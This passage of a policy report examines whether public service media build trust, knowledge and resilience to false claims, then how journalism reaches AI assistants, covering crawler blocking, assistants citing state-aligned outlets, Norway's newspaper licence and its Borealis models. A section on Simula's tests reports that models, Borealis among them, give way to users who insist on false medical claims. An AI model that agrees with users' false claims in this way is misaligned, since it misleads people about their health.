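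The two findings conflict only slightly. If using a public broadcaster really raised a person's trust by 0.2 points, about the average of Chan and Yi's gaps, the extra 73 percentage points of users in Austria would raise the national average by about 0.15, just above the top of that range. So part of the gap between users and non-users probably exists because trusting people choose public broadcasters. But Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also held constant how much television news people watched and how much outside influence they thought the media were under. If public broadcasters raise trust by changing those things, this method would hide some of their effect.

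Differences between countries accounted for only 3.3% of the measured variation in trust, and the rest was between people in the same country. The strongest predictor of trust was whether people believed that politicians or businesses had undue influence over the news. A person one standard deviation more suspicious of such influence than average trusted news about half a point less. Distrustful people may also be quicker to suspect influence. Still, this result and the 71% of critics who complained about influence in 2026 suggest that independence matters more for trust than a broadcaster's budget or audience size.

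Japan fits the rainmaker theory poorly. On Pickering and Sunahara's seven-point trust scale, Japanese respondents gave NHK 3.11, lower than news on social media (3.40) and newspapers and television in general (3.79). NHK gets nearly all its income from the public. In England, the BBC scored 3.55, newspapers and television in general 3.52, and social media news 2.44. Japanese respondents therefore trusted traditional news slightly more than English respondents did, but trusted their public broadcaster less. The comparison covers only two countries, and people in different cultures may use such scales differently.

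An experiment could show how readers react when they learn that the state funds a news outlet. Researchers would show all participants the same article, tell a random half that its publisher receives public money, and ask everyone how much they trust it. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points on a five-point scale would take about 1,600 readers in each half, if answers vary as much as they do in the 35-country survey. The result would help local newspapers that have to disclose a grant, but it would not show whether the grant had made them more trustworthy, because both groups would read the same article.

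### Political knowledge

Researchers can measure knowledge better than trust because quiz questions have right answers. For *Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2012), people in six countries answered 10 to 16 questions in 2010. Some were about public affairs, such as Angela Merkel's job or the unemployment rate, and others were about sport and celebrities, such as why Tiger Woods had stopped playing golf.

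People who are already well informed may choose public news, so the researchers used matching. They compared people who watched public television news at least five days a week with people who watched it less often but were similar in age, education, interest in news, and use of newspapers and radio. They did the same for commercial television news. The table shows how much higher or lower regular viewers scored on the whole quiz, in standard deviations.

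| Country | Regular viewers of public news | Regular viewers of commercial news |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | +0.47 | +0.12 |
| Japan | +0.46 | +0.24 |
| United Kingdom | +0.31 | −0.30 |
| Canada | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| South Korea | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Italy | −0.11 | +0.14 |

An effect of 0.47 would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 68th percentile in how informed they are. The results for public news were statistically significant in Norway, Japan, Britain and Canada, but not in South Korea or Italy.

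Public broadcasting's knowledge advantage over commercial news was largest in countries where the broadcaster had a large audience, got most of its income from public sources, and had strong legal protection from politicians. Italy's RAI had the least protection, and its viewers knew no more than similar people who watched it less. This pattern fits the argument for arm's-length funding, but it comes from six countries, or five for legal protection because South Korea had no score, and Soroka and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm it statistically.

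The British result for commercial news is a reason for caution, because it is hard to see how watching ITV news could make people know less. Soroka and colleagues suggest that it might keep them from better sources, but they accept that less informed people may also be more likely to choose ITV. If matching failed to remove that difference, it may also have failed to remove a similar one among BBC viewers, and some of the BBC's +0.31 would then reflect who watches it.

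Panel studies deal with this better, because researchers question the same people several times and see whose knowledge grows. Their results are mixed:

- In Sweden in 2014, Jesper Strömbäck questioned people four times, covering a general election, a European election and a period without an election. Following public service news increased knowledge in all three, according to Cushion's *PSM Contribution to Democracy*.
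- In Norway, a panel of participants in an election study gave no evidence that NRK's news taught people more than commercial news did.
- In the Netherlands and Denmark, a panel on European Union affairs found a benefit from public news only in certain contexts.

The Norwegian panel's results are hard to reconcile with those of Soroka and colleagues, who found their largest effect in Norway. The results may differ because Soroka and colleagues compared regular viewers with everyone else, while the panel compared NRK with its commercial rivals. If Norway's commercial news is also good, NRK will have little advantage even if its viewers learn a lot. The Swedish study found that one public news programme taught viewers more than another. Strömbäck concluded that "it is not ownership per se that is decisive", since format and content matter too.

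Comparing viewers with non-viewers could also underestimate a public broadcaster's effect. Stephen Cushion, who studies television news at Cardiff University, argues that a well-funded public broadcaster raises the standard of its commercial competitors, who have to match it to keep their audience. His example is Sky News, which did not copy its American sister channel, Fox News, although he also credits British impartiality rules. If the BBC makes ITV's news better, people who never watch the BBC benefit too, and a comparison of the two audiences would miss that benefit.

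Television also used to inform people who had not gone looking for news, because bulletins placed between popular programmes reached some viewers who only wanted to watch the programmes. Soroka and colleagues cite research showing that people with little interest in politics were still fairly well informed in European countries with strong public broadcasters, while Americans with similarly little interest knew very little.

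That may work less well now. The Reuters Institute's *Old, Educated, and Politically Diverse* found that in eight countries the audience for public service news was older and better educated than average. Broadcasters' websites mostly reached the same people as their television and radio news. Viewers now choose more of what they watch, and an AI assistant answers only the question a user asks. Someone who uses ChatGPT to check a football score won't come across the evening's political news, even if NRK reported it well. The 2010 results are therefore better evidence for the effects of public television than for those of publicly funded articles summarised by an assistant.

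### Belief in false claims

Most of the argument about resilience in Europe draws on a framework by Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst. *Resilience to Online Disinformation* (2020) lists seven conditions that make a country vulnerable, including political polarisation, low trust in news and weak public service media. They argue that strong public broadcasters make people more knowledgeable, partly by pushing commercial rivals to improve, and that people who know more about a subject rely less on their existing opinions when they judge a new claim about it.

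Humprecht and colleagues sorted 18 Western democracies into three groups, using conditions they expected to produce resilience to false claims. Strong public media was one of those conditions. One group, which includes the Nordic countries, was classed as highly resilient. The other two, which include the polarised countries of southern Europe and the United States, were classed as having low resilience. Because public media was part of the classification, a separate test is needed to show whether strong public broadcasters protect countries such as Norway.

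*Complicating the Resilience Model* (Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie, 2022) summarises a study that used a 2018 survey asking people whether they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. People reported fewer such stories in countries where trust in news was higher and where fewer people got their news from social media. The strength of the public broadcaster made no significant difference.

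This is weak evidence against public broadcasters. The analysis could easily miss a real effect because it tries to separate the effects of seven conditions using only 18 countries. The survey question is also a poor measure of misinformation, because it records what people think is false. Someone who thinks journalists lie will report accurate stories as made up, while someone who believes every hoax will report none.

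In a second study in 2021, Humprecht and colleagues asked individuals, this time in six countries, whether they would like, share or comment on false stories. Using public service media made no significant difference in five of the countries. In France, people who used it were more willing than others to engage with the stories in these ways, which is the opposite of what the framework predicts.

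Boulianne and colleagues then surveyed people in the United States, Canada, Britain and France in February 2021, asking whether they had heard several prominent false stories about Covid-19, thought they had seen misinformation, and had shared any. People who used social media more scored higher on all three measures. Britons did best overall, but neither trust in the news nor use of the BBC, France Télévisions or Canada's CBC made people more resilient, at least in the short term.

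None of these studies measured whether people believed the false claims. Boulianne and colleagues counted having heard a false story as a sign of low resilience, but a broadcaster has to describe a rumour to debunk it, so attentive BBC viewers may know more false stories than other people and believe fewer of them. Sharing a false story doesn't always show belief either, because some people share it to mock it.

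The nearest evidence on belief comes from American research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Dolores Albarracín, cited by Boulianne and colleagues. People who used mainstream outlets such as NBC News and *The New York Times* were more likely to have correct beliefs about Covid-19, while people who used conservative outlets such as Fox News were more likely to believe misinformation about how it spread and how deadly it was. These outlets are all commercial, so the finding supports the idea that an outlet's quality matters but doesn't show that public funding improves quality. It may also reflect beliefs people held before they chose their outlets.

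A useful study would ask the same people several times to judge whether each of a mix of true and false claims was true, and record which news they used in between. It could be run quite cheaply in Norway, where nearly everybody can already use the public broadcaster, NRK. Researchers could also pay a random half of the participants to watch a daily bulletin for a month, which would remove most of the uncertainty caused by people choosing for themselves whether to watch.

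The case that public funding makes people resist false claims currently rests on evidence about knowledge and the assumption that better-informed people are more resistant. This assumption is plausible for claims closely related to what the news has covered. Someone who has followed reports on a hospital closure will be harder to fool about that hospital, but not necessarily about a war on another continent.

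### The health of democracy

The most ambitious claim is that public broadcasters improve democracy. Neff and Pickard compared 33 countries from seven regions using the 2019 Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. The index combines scores for elections, the working of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties into one mark out of ten. They used a rank correlation to compare the order of countries on this index with their order on other measures. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

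The democracy index had a correlation of 0.75 with a public broadcaster's total income per resident, 0.68 with public money alone, and 0.38 with the broadcaster's audience share. But the index's correlation with GDP per resident was 0.73, so a country's wealth predicts its democracy score almost as well as its broadcaster's income does.

Rich countries also spend more public money on broadcasting, with a correlation of 0.69. Neff and Pickard do not calculate how much of the link with democracy remains once income is taken out, but their figures allow an estimate using the standard formula for a partial correlation:

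(0.683 − 0.692 × 0.732) / √[(1 − 0.692²) × (1 − 0.732²)] ≈ 0.36

Controlling for income cuts the correlation between public funding and democracy from 0.68 to about 0.36. With only 33 countries, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. The estimate is also rough because Neff and Pickard used GDP from different years for different correlations. Income seems to explain a large part of the relationship, but perhaps not all of it.

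Some of the remaining link may come from how the index works. Its civil liberties score includes media freedom, so a country scores higher partly because it has an independent broadcaster. Neff and Pickard also left out countries that would have tested the theory harder. They chose only full or "flawed" democracies, and did not include Hungary or Poland, where governments had put public broadcasters under heavy political pressure.

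Their most striking result is that countries that set a broadcaster's budget for several years at a time had higher democracy scores, even after adjusting for four other safeguards, such as a separate supervisory board. Only seven countries did so: Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Iceland, Germany, Britain and Australia. All seven are rich, long-established democracies, and the calculation did not adjust for income. Multi-year funding may well protect a broadcaster, but these countries have many other advantages that could explain their scores.

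Neff and Pickard suggest a "virtuous circle" in which wealth, public media and democracy strengthen one another, though they do not claim to have shown causation. This is a reasonable guess, but it is hard to disprove because it predicts a correlation whichever factor comes first. Benton thinks more money for American public media would do some good, but that even ten times as much would do little to heal the divisions that kept it small.

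Changes over time would be more informative than a single year. Neff and Pickard mention the United States' fall from a full democracy to a flawed one on the index in 2016 alongside its low spending on public media. But that spending had been low for decades while the country still scored well, so it cannot explain the timing of the fall.

The 2025 cuts to US public broadcasting may allow a better test. Some local stations lost a much larger share of their income than others, so researchers could track what people know and believe in each area, much as they tracked borrowing costs after newspapers closed. The worst-hit stations are mostly in rural areas and on tribal land, so a study would need to compare those areas with similar ones whose stations kept their funding.

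### When distrust is reasonable

Nearly all of this research treats more trust as a success, which is right only if the broadcaster deserves it. If Serbia's protesters were right in 2025 about the coverage on RTS, the country's public broadcaster, a viewer who believed everything on it during the protests might have been less well informed than one who believed nothing.

Audiences seem to notice control to some extent. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues cite a study by Yariv Tsfati and Gal Ariely in which state ownership of television was associated with higher trust in the media in democracies and lower trust elsewhere. The negative scores in Serbia and Slovakia fit this pattern.

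Distrust of this kind is a poor defence, however, because it can spread to outlets that do not deserve it. In the five countries where opinion of public service news is negative, between 19% and 32% of people trust most news. Distrust also mainly protects people who were already sceptical of the government. In Italy the left, which is in opposition, dislikes public service news much more than the right does. If the same is true of captured broadcasters elsewhere, government supporters believe what the government wants them to believe.

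A better measure than trust is the gap between how often people believe true reports and how often they believe false ones. Suppose people believe 60% of true reports and 30% of false ones (invented figures). A campaign to make them more trusting might raise these to 70% and 40%. A survey would show more trust in news, but people would be no better at telling true reports from false ones. Teaching them to check claims might instead lower the figures to 58% and 15%. Trust would fall, but people would believe half as many false reports.

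A rule requiring AI assistants to treat all public service media as reliable would have removed their warnings about Hungary's public broadcaster.

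## Getting public journalism and research into AI answers and social feeds

Norway's government can help pay a newspaper to investigate a hospital closure, but it cannot make ChatGPT use the article or Instagram show it. The companies that run the assistants and feeds make those decisions, as do publishers, many of whom deny AI companies access to their articles.

### Two ways into an AI system

Şimşek explains that AI companies use journalism at two stages, training and retrieval. In training, a company copies huge amounts of text and adjusts a language model until it predicts that text well. The model picks up vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge. Training on old newspapers can teach a model what a Norwegian county authority does, but the model must retrieve recent reporting to answer questions about what the authority decided last night.

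A paywall can keep journalism and research out of both AI answers and social feeds. Publishers can also ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away by naming them in robots.txt, a public file on the website. The big AI companies mostly respect these requests. For a firmer block, a publisher can set its server to refuse the crawlers. OpenAI uses one crawler to gather training text and another to fetch pages for users, so a newspaper can block the first and still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

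Search engines may also index pages in small languages poorly, as the Hindi test suggested, and models have less text in those languages to train on. The documentation for *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, a model from the National Library of Norway's AI laboratory (NbAiLab), lists 24.3 billion words of training text in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, 1.1 billion in Nynorsk, the other official form, and 42 million in Northern Sámi. The laboratory used the Nynorsk text ten times over to give it more weight, which may improve the model's Nynorsk but adds no facts.

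### Who shuts AI companies out

Reliable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that regularly publish false or misleading stories, based on ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the others. The share among reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023.

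The gap shrinks a little when blocking by servers is counted as well as robots.txt. Servers refused two crawler names associated with Anthropic at 16.9% of the reputable sites and 9.8% of the misinformation sites, most of which had not listed them in robots.txt. When a site blocks one crawler, others can still read it. Even so, between 40% and 50% of reputable sites barred the crawler that ChatGPT uses to fetch pages for users, so the restrictions affect live answers as well as training.

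*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models this pattern mathematically. In the model, AI answers reduce visits, the best publishers block AI first because they have other income, and the remaining open web gets worse. The available figures fit the first steps, since about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. They do not measure how much worse the answers become.

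### What assistants cite instead

The most direct figures come from *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that campaigns for tougher policies towards Iran, Russia and China. In late 2025, researchers put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and asked for sources each time. In 57% of the answers, at least one source was an outlet that FDD considers aligned with a state. FDD blames this on Western newspapers using paywalls and blocking crawlers, while outlets such as China Daily and Turkey's Anadolu Agency are free to read.

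The 57% depends heavily on how FDD classifies Al Jazeera, which the Qatari government mostly funds. By FDD's count, assistants cited it for 52% of the questions. Al Jazeera has had reporters in Gaza throughout a war in which Israel kept most foreign journalists out, so assistants have good reason to cite it on Gaza, though they should disclose the Qatari funding. Citations of the Russian state agency TASS and the Pravda network, which appeared for 20% of neutrally worded questions about Ukraine, are harder to defend.

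FDD also did not test whether blocking caused these citations. When Claude cited a Pravda site for casualty figures, a Google search for the same question showed no Pravda site in its first 100 results. Google's search engine may have ranked sources better than the one Claude used. A better test would compare AI answers to the same questions before and after a newspaper opens its site to AI crawlers, to find out which sources the newspaper displaces.

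Other studies differ on the size of the problem. At a launch event transcribed as FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue said that about one in five answers in the institute's test on Ukraine cited Russian state media. The share rose as the questions became more slanted but changed little between the five languages tested. In a test reported by Euronews (2026), five chatbots treated lurid claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, including one that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products, as one side of a legitimate debate. But the researchers based their prompts on that organisation's articles, and few people ask questions like that.

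Greene and Shapiro, in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticise earlier work for relying on a small number of questions. They built an automated, repeatable test, ran it on five models, and found much lower rates of Kremlin-aligned answers and citations than the earlier work had, particularly for questions that resemble ordinary searches. Newspaper closures therefore probably do more harm by leaving assistants without good local facts than by leading ordinary users to propaganda.

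### The publisher's dilemma

A newspaper that lets AI companies crawl its site may lose readers who are satisfied with a summary, but it may also lose readers by blocking the crawlers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large newspaper sites, about three-quarters of which started blocking AI crawlers at various times from mid-2023. They compared sites that had just started blocking with sites that had not yet blocked or never did. Weekly visits to the blockers fell by about 7% within six weeks.

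Some of those lost visits could have been from the crawlers themselves, so the researchers also used American households' browsing records. These showed a similar fall, but the estimate was less precise. Zhao and Berman think the most likely explanation is that people saw a newspaper's name less often in AI answers and so visited its site less. Publishers that expected to lose readers may also have been quicker to block the crawlers, which would make the estimated effect too large. Some publishers have since let the crawlers back in.

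The study covers the period before Google added AI summaries to its search results in May 2024, so opening up may cost a newspaper more now.

Publishers are also worse off acting separately. AI companies can easily replace one national newspaper that blocks them. If every newspaper blocked them, they might have to pay. But any newspaper that then reopened would become the source that assistants cite, so each publisher has a reason to stop blocking. Small local papers also can't easily coordinate a joint block.

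Public broadcasters should find the choice easier, because their income does not depend on visits and their job is to inform everyone. Many are still wary, because an assistant can put errors under their name. In 2025 the BBC threatened to sue Perplexity for using its material. Şimşek reports that Apple suspended its AI-written news alerts after the BBC objected to false notifications that carried the BBC's name. Suzgun and colleagues warn that chatbots from companies with freer access to the BBC's site had an advantage in their test.

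The public broadcaster NRK and the private publisher Schibsted have supplied text for language models developed at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, according to *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026). This was safer for them than opening their sites to everyone, because they knew who would use the text and for what.

### Norway's licensed newspapers

The Norwegian government wanted to know whether copyrighted text was worth paying for as AI training data. In the Mímir project, the National Library and several research institutions trained similar Norwegian language models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers, then compared them on the same Norwegian tasks. Adding both newspapers and books tended to improve the results, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse. The tasks tested things like reading comprehension and general knowledge, so the project doesn't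 show whether the added text would improve answers about current events.

The National Library used these results to negotiate with Kopinor, which licenses the copying of Norwegian books and newspapers for authors and publishers. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), signed in December 2025, the library pays NOK 45 million a year, rising with inflation, to train models on newspaper text. That is about a tenth of what Norway spends on production grants for newspapers. Neither side can end the agreement before 2028. Kopinor's *Arsmelding 2025* (2026) reports that the two sides have also agreed on terms for books.

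The licence is collective, so small publishers get a deal too. Once the authorities approve Kopinor as representative, the licence can extend to publishers it does not represent. Any publisher may withdraw its work from future training. Publishers can also have articles removed from the collection, for example because they are defamatory, which matters if a newspaper has published something false. Some of the money also goes to the people who wrote the articles. *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* (Greger, 2026) reports that journalists at the newspapers covered may get up to about NOK 10,000 each before Christmas.

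The agreement does much less for people who ask an assistant about the news. In effect, newspaper text must be at least a year old when the library releases a model that uses it. Nobody may use the licensed text to train specialised models that deliver news, and users of the library's models may not build services that mainly replace access to the newspapers. The library may not pass the text on to other companies, so the payment does not improve ChatGPT or Gemini, which far more Norwegians use. These limits protect the newspapers' subscriptions, and publishers might not have signed without them.

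### Borealis

The library released the first versions of its Borealis models in May 2026, in five sizes. They build on Gemma, a family of models that Google lets others download and adapt. The library released one set whose training included about 10,000 newspaper-based exercises in writing headlines and opening paragraphs, and another set trained without them. The National Library of Norway (2026) reports "slight improvements" on some measures from the newspaper exercises and expects larger ones from training on full articles. Sigma2, the state company that runs Norway's supercomputers, reports in *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) that models trained on full articles followed in August.

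In the Borealis 2 preview, licensed newspapers supply about 10% of the original training text. They supply 13% of the Bokmål but 29% of the Nynorsk, so the licence makes the most difference to the smaller written language. The newspaper collection holds only about 24,000 words of Northern Sámi, although the government subsidises Sámi newspapers. Books, websites and other collections supply nearly all of the rest.

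Simula, a Norwegian research institute, tested 21 models, including 15 versions of Borealis, for a report summarised in its *State of AI in Norway. "Evaluation is what makes us robust"* (2026). One AI model played a user who kept pressing over several turns, and another scored the answers for safety from 0 to 100. In Norwegian health scenarios, Borealis scored up to 22.8 points higher than the Gemma model it was built on. These versions were trained on almost no newspaper text, so the improvement came from other Norwegian training and is little help in judging the value of the licence.

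The two largest Borealis models scored 3.5 to 5.1 points lower than Gemma on resisting false claims. The researchers suspect that training in Norwegian made them more fluent but also more likely to agree with users. Every model had this weakness, and in the hardest medical cases, 85–92% of answers failed badly when the user insisted on something false. A model with excellent Norwegian could therefore make a user's mistake sound more convincing.

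Simula thinks the quickest improvements would come from changing the software around the model, such as by having the model look up rules in Lovdata, Norway's legal database, and Helsenorge, its public health website. Retrieval from these public sources could use a foreign model just as well as Borealis.

Hans-Petter Nygård-Hansen, a commentator for the magazine Computerworld, also doubts that Borealis makes Norway independent. In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (2026), he praises the state for paying for journalism instead of treating it as free raw material, but points out that Google built the foundation model. The library's IT director says Norway has no chance otherwise. Still, hospitals and councils can run Borealis on their own machines, which keeps sensitive information in-house.

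It is too early to know how many people Borealis will reach. Sigma2's chief executive described a pupil who would soon ask a chatbot for homework help on a school laptop. Schools may be Borealis's best route to the public, because a municipality can choose which assistant pupils use, while adults choose their own.

### When Meta removed news in Canada

In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada in response to the Online News Act, which required the largest platforms to pay publishers whose work they carried. Google instead agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

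A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research project at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that Canadian news outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on the two platforms. Other networks did not make up for this, and the outlets' total engagement across social media fell by about 43%. Around 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting. Only about one in five Canadians knew that Meta was blocking news.

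People kept using Facebook and discussing current affairs there. Members of political groups posted screenshots of articles instead of links, and posts by politicians, commentators and other users took the place of posts from news outlets. The observatory concluded that Canadians were still learning about politics on Meta's platforms, but from more biased and less factual material. Two weeks after the block began, a wildfire forced about 20,000 people to leave Yellowknife, and some residents got round the block by sharing screenshots of news reports.

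These figures show that a platform can remove most of a country's journalism from its feeds without losing its audience. Meta therefore had little reason to lift the block, which was still in place in late 2025. The block also covered newsrooms that had received public support all along. The figures measure engagement, which is not the same as reading, and they do not show that Canadians now believe more false stories.

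Canadian publishers are suing OpenAI and Anthropic over the use of their articles. MediaPolicy.ca expects a US Supreme Court ruling in favour of the AI companies to influence the Canadian courts.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence rules | Feeds and assistants would have to rank approved outlets higher | Somebody has to decide which outlets to approve |
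| Mandatory payment | Newsrooms would earn money when platforms or AI companies use their work | A company can drop the news instead of paying |
| Licensing | Developers could use text that is now closed to them | Nobody has to show the result to users, and separate deals favour large publishers |
| Citation duties | Users could see where an answer came from | Few people click, and a cited source can be wrong |
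| Open research archives | Assistants could read research findings in full | Much research is in English and written for specialists |

Prominence rules are the only remedy here that directly changes what people see. They already exist for television, where Britain's Media Act of 2024 requires the makers of many internet-connected sets to display public broadcasters' apps prominently. That is fairly simple, because there are few broadcasters and a screen has limited slots. Ranking millions of posts or web pages would be much harder, and a government could use the rules to promote a broadcaster it controls.

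FDD suggests a softer version, in which AI companies keep their own lists of state-aligned outlets, label those outlets, and rank them lower when independent sources exist. It would judge outlets by ownership, editorial independence and press freedom in their home country. Companies could not leave this to their models, since Claude missed Iran's Press TV when FDD asked it to pick out the state-aligned outlets in FDD's data. But human experts would also disagree about which outlets to list, as the argument about Al Jazeera shows.

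Mandatory payment addresses publishers' lost income, but it can make journalism less visible, as it did in Canada when Meta dropped news. AI companies may find it harder than Meta did to give up news, since an assistant without recent sources cannot answer questions about recent events. They could still avoid paying by using foreign outlets, which assistants already favour in many countries.

How a payment scheme divides the money also matters. Some researchers propose using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each contributor the average of what it adds across every order in which contributors could be included. In an invented example, an answer draws on two national newspapers that report the same fact, worth 60% of the answer's value, and a local newspaper that alone reports another, worth 40%. Whichever national newspaper is included first adds 60% and the other adds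 nothing, so each averages 30%. The local newspaper always adds 40%, so it would earn more from this answer than either national newspaper, whereas deals based on audience size would give it very little. But few people ask about any one village, so total payments to its newspaper might still be small.

A duty to cite sources would help publishers get credit. *When Search Eats the Web* reports that assistants read several relevant pages for a typical answer without naming them. The duty would also let researchers check which countries' outlets the companies rely on. It would do less for accuracy, because Suzgun and colleagues found no clear link between citing sources and being right. A user who follows a citation may also land on a page more misleading than the answer.

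Open archives are the easiest remedy for research, because the state has already paid for the findings and universities do not depend on subscriptions to their papers. A government could require every funded project to publish a short summary in the national language, with the underlying data, on a page that software can read. This would not replace journalism, because research archives do not cover local news such as council meetings. The text used for Borealis also includes only about 4 million words of laws from Lovdata, against 3.5 billion words from licensed newspapers.

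Newspapers are harder to open because most need subscribers. Norway's production grants may discourage opening, since a newspaper can lose support when its income from readers falls. As a compromise, a government could pay newspapers extra to open their articles to assistants after about a month. Most subscribers pay for recent news, so newspapers should lose little income. An assistant could then explain the background to a school closure, even if it could not report the latest vote. A government could test this with a few dozen local newspapers, comparing their subscriptions and assistants' answers about their towns with the results for similar newspapers that did not open their articles.
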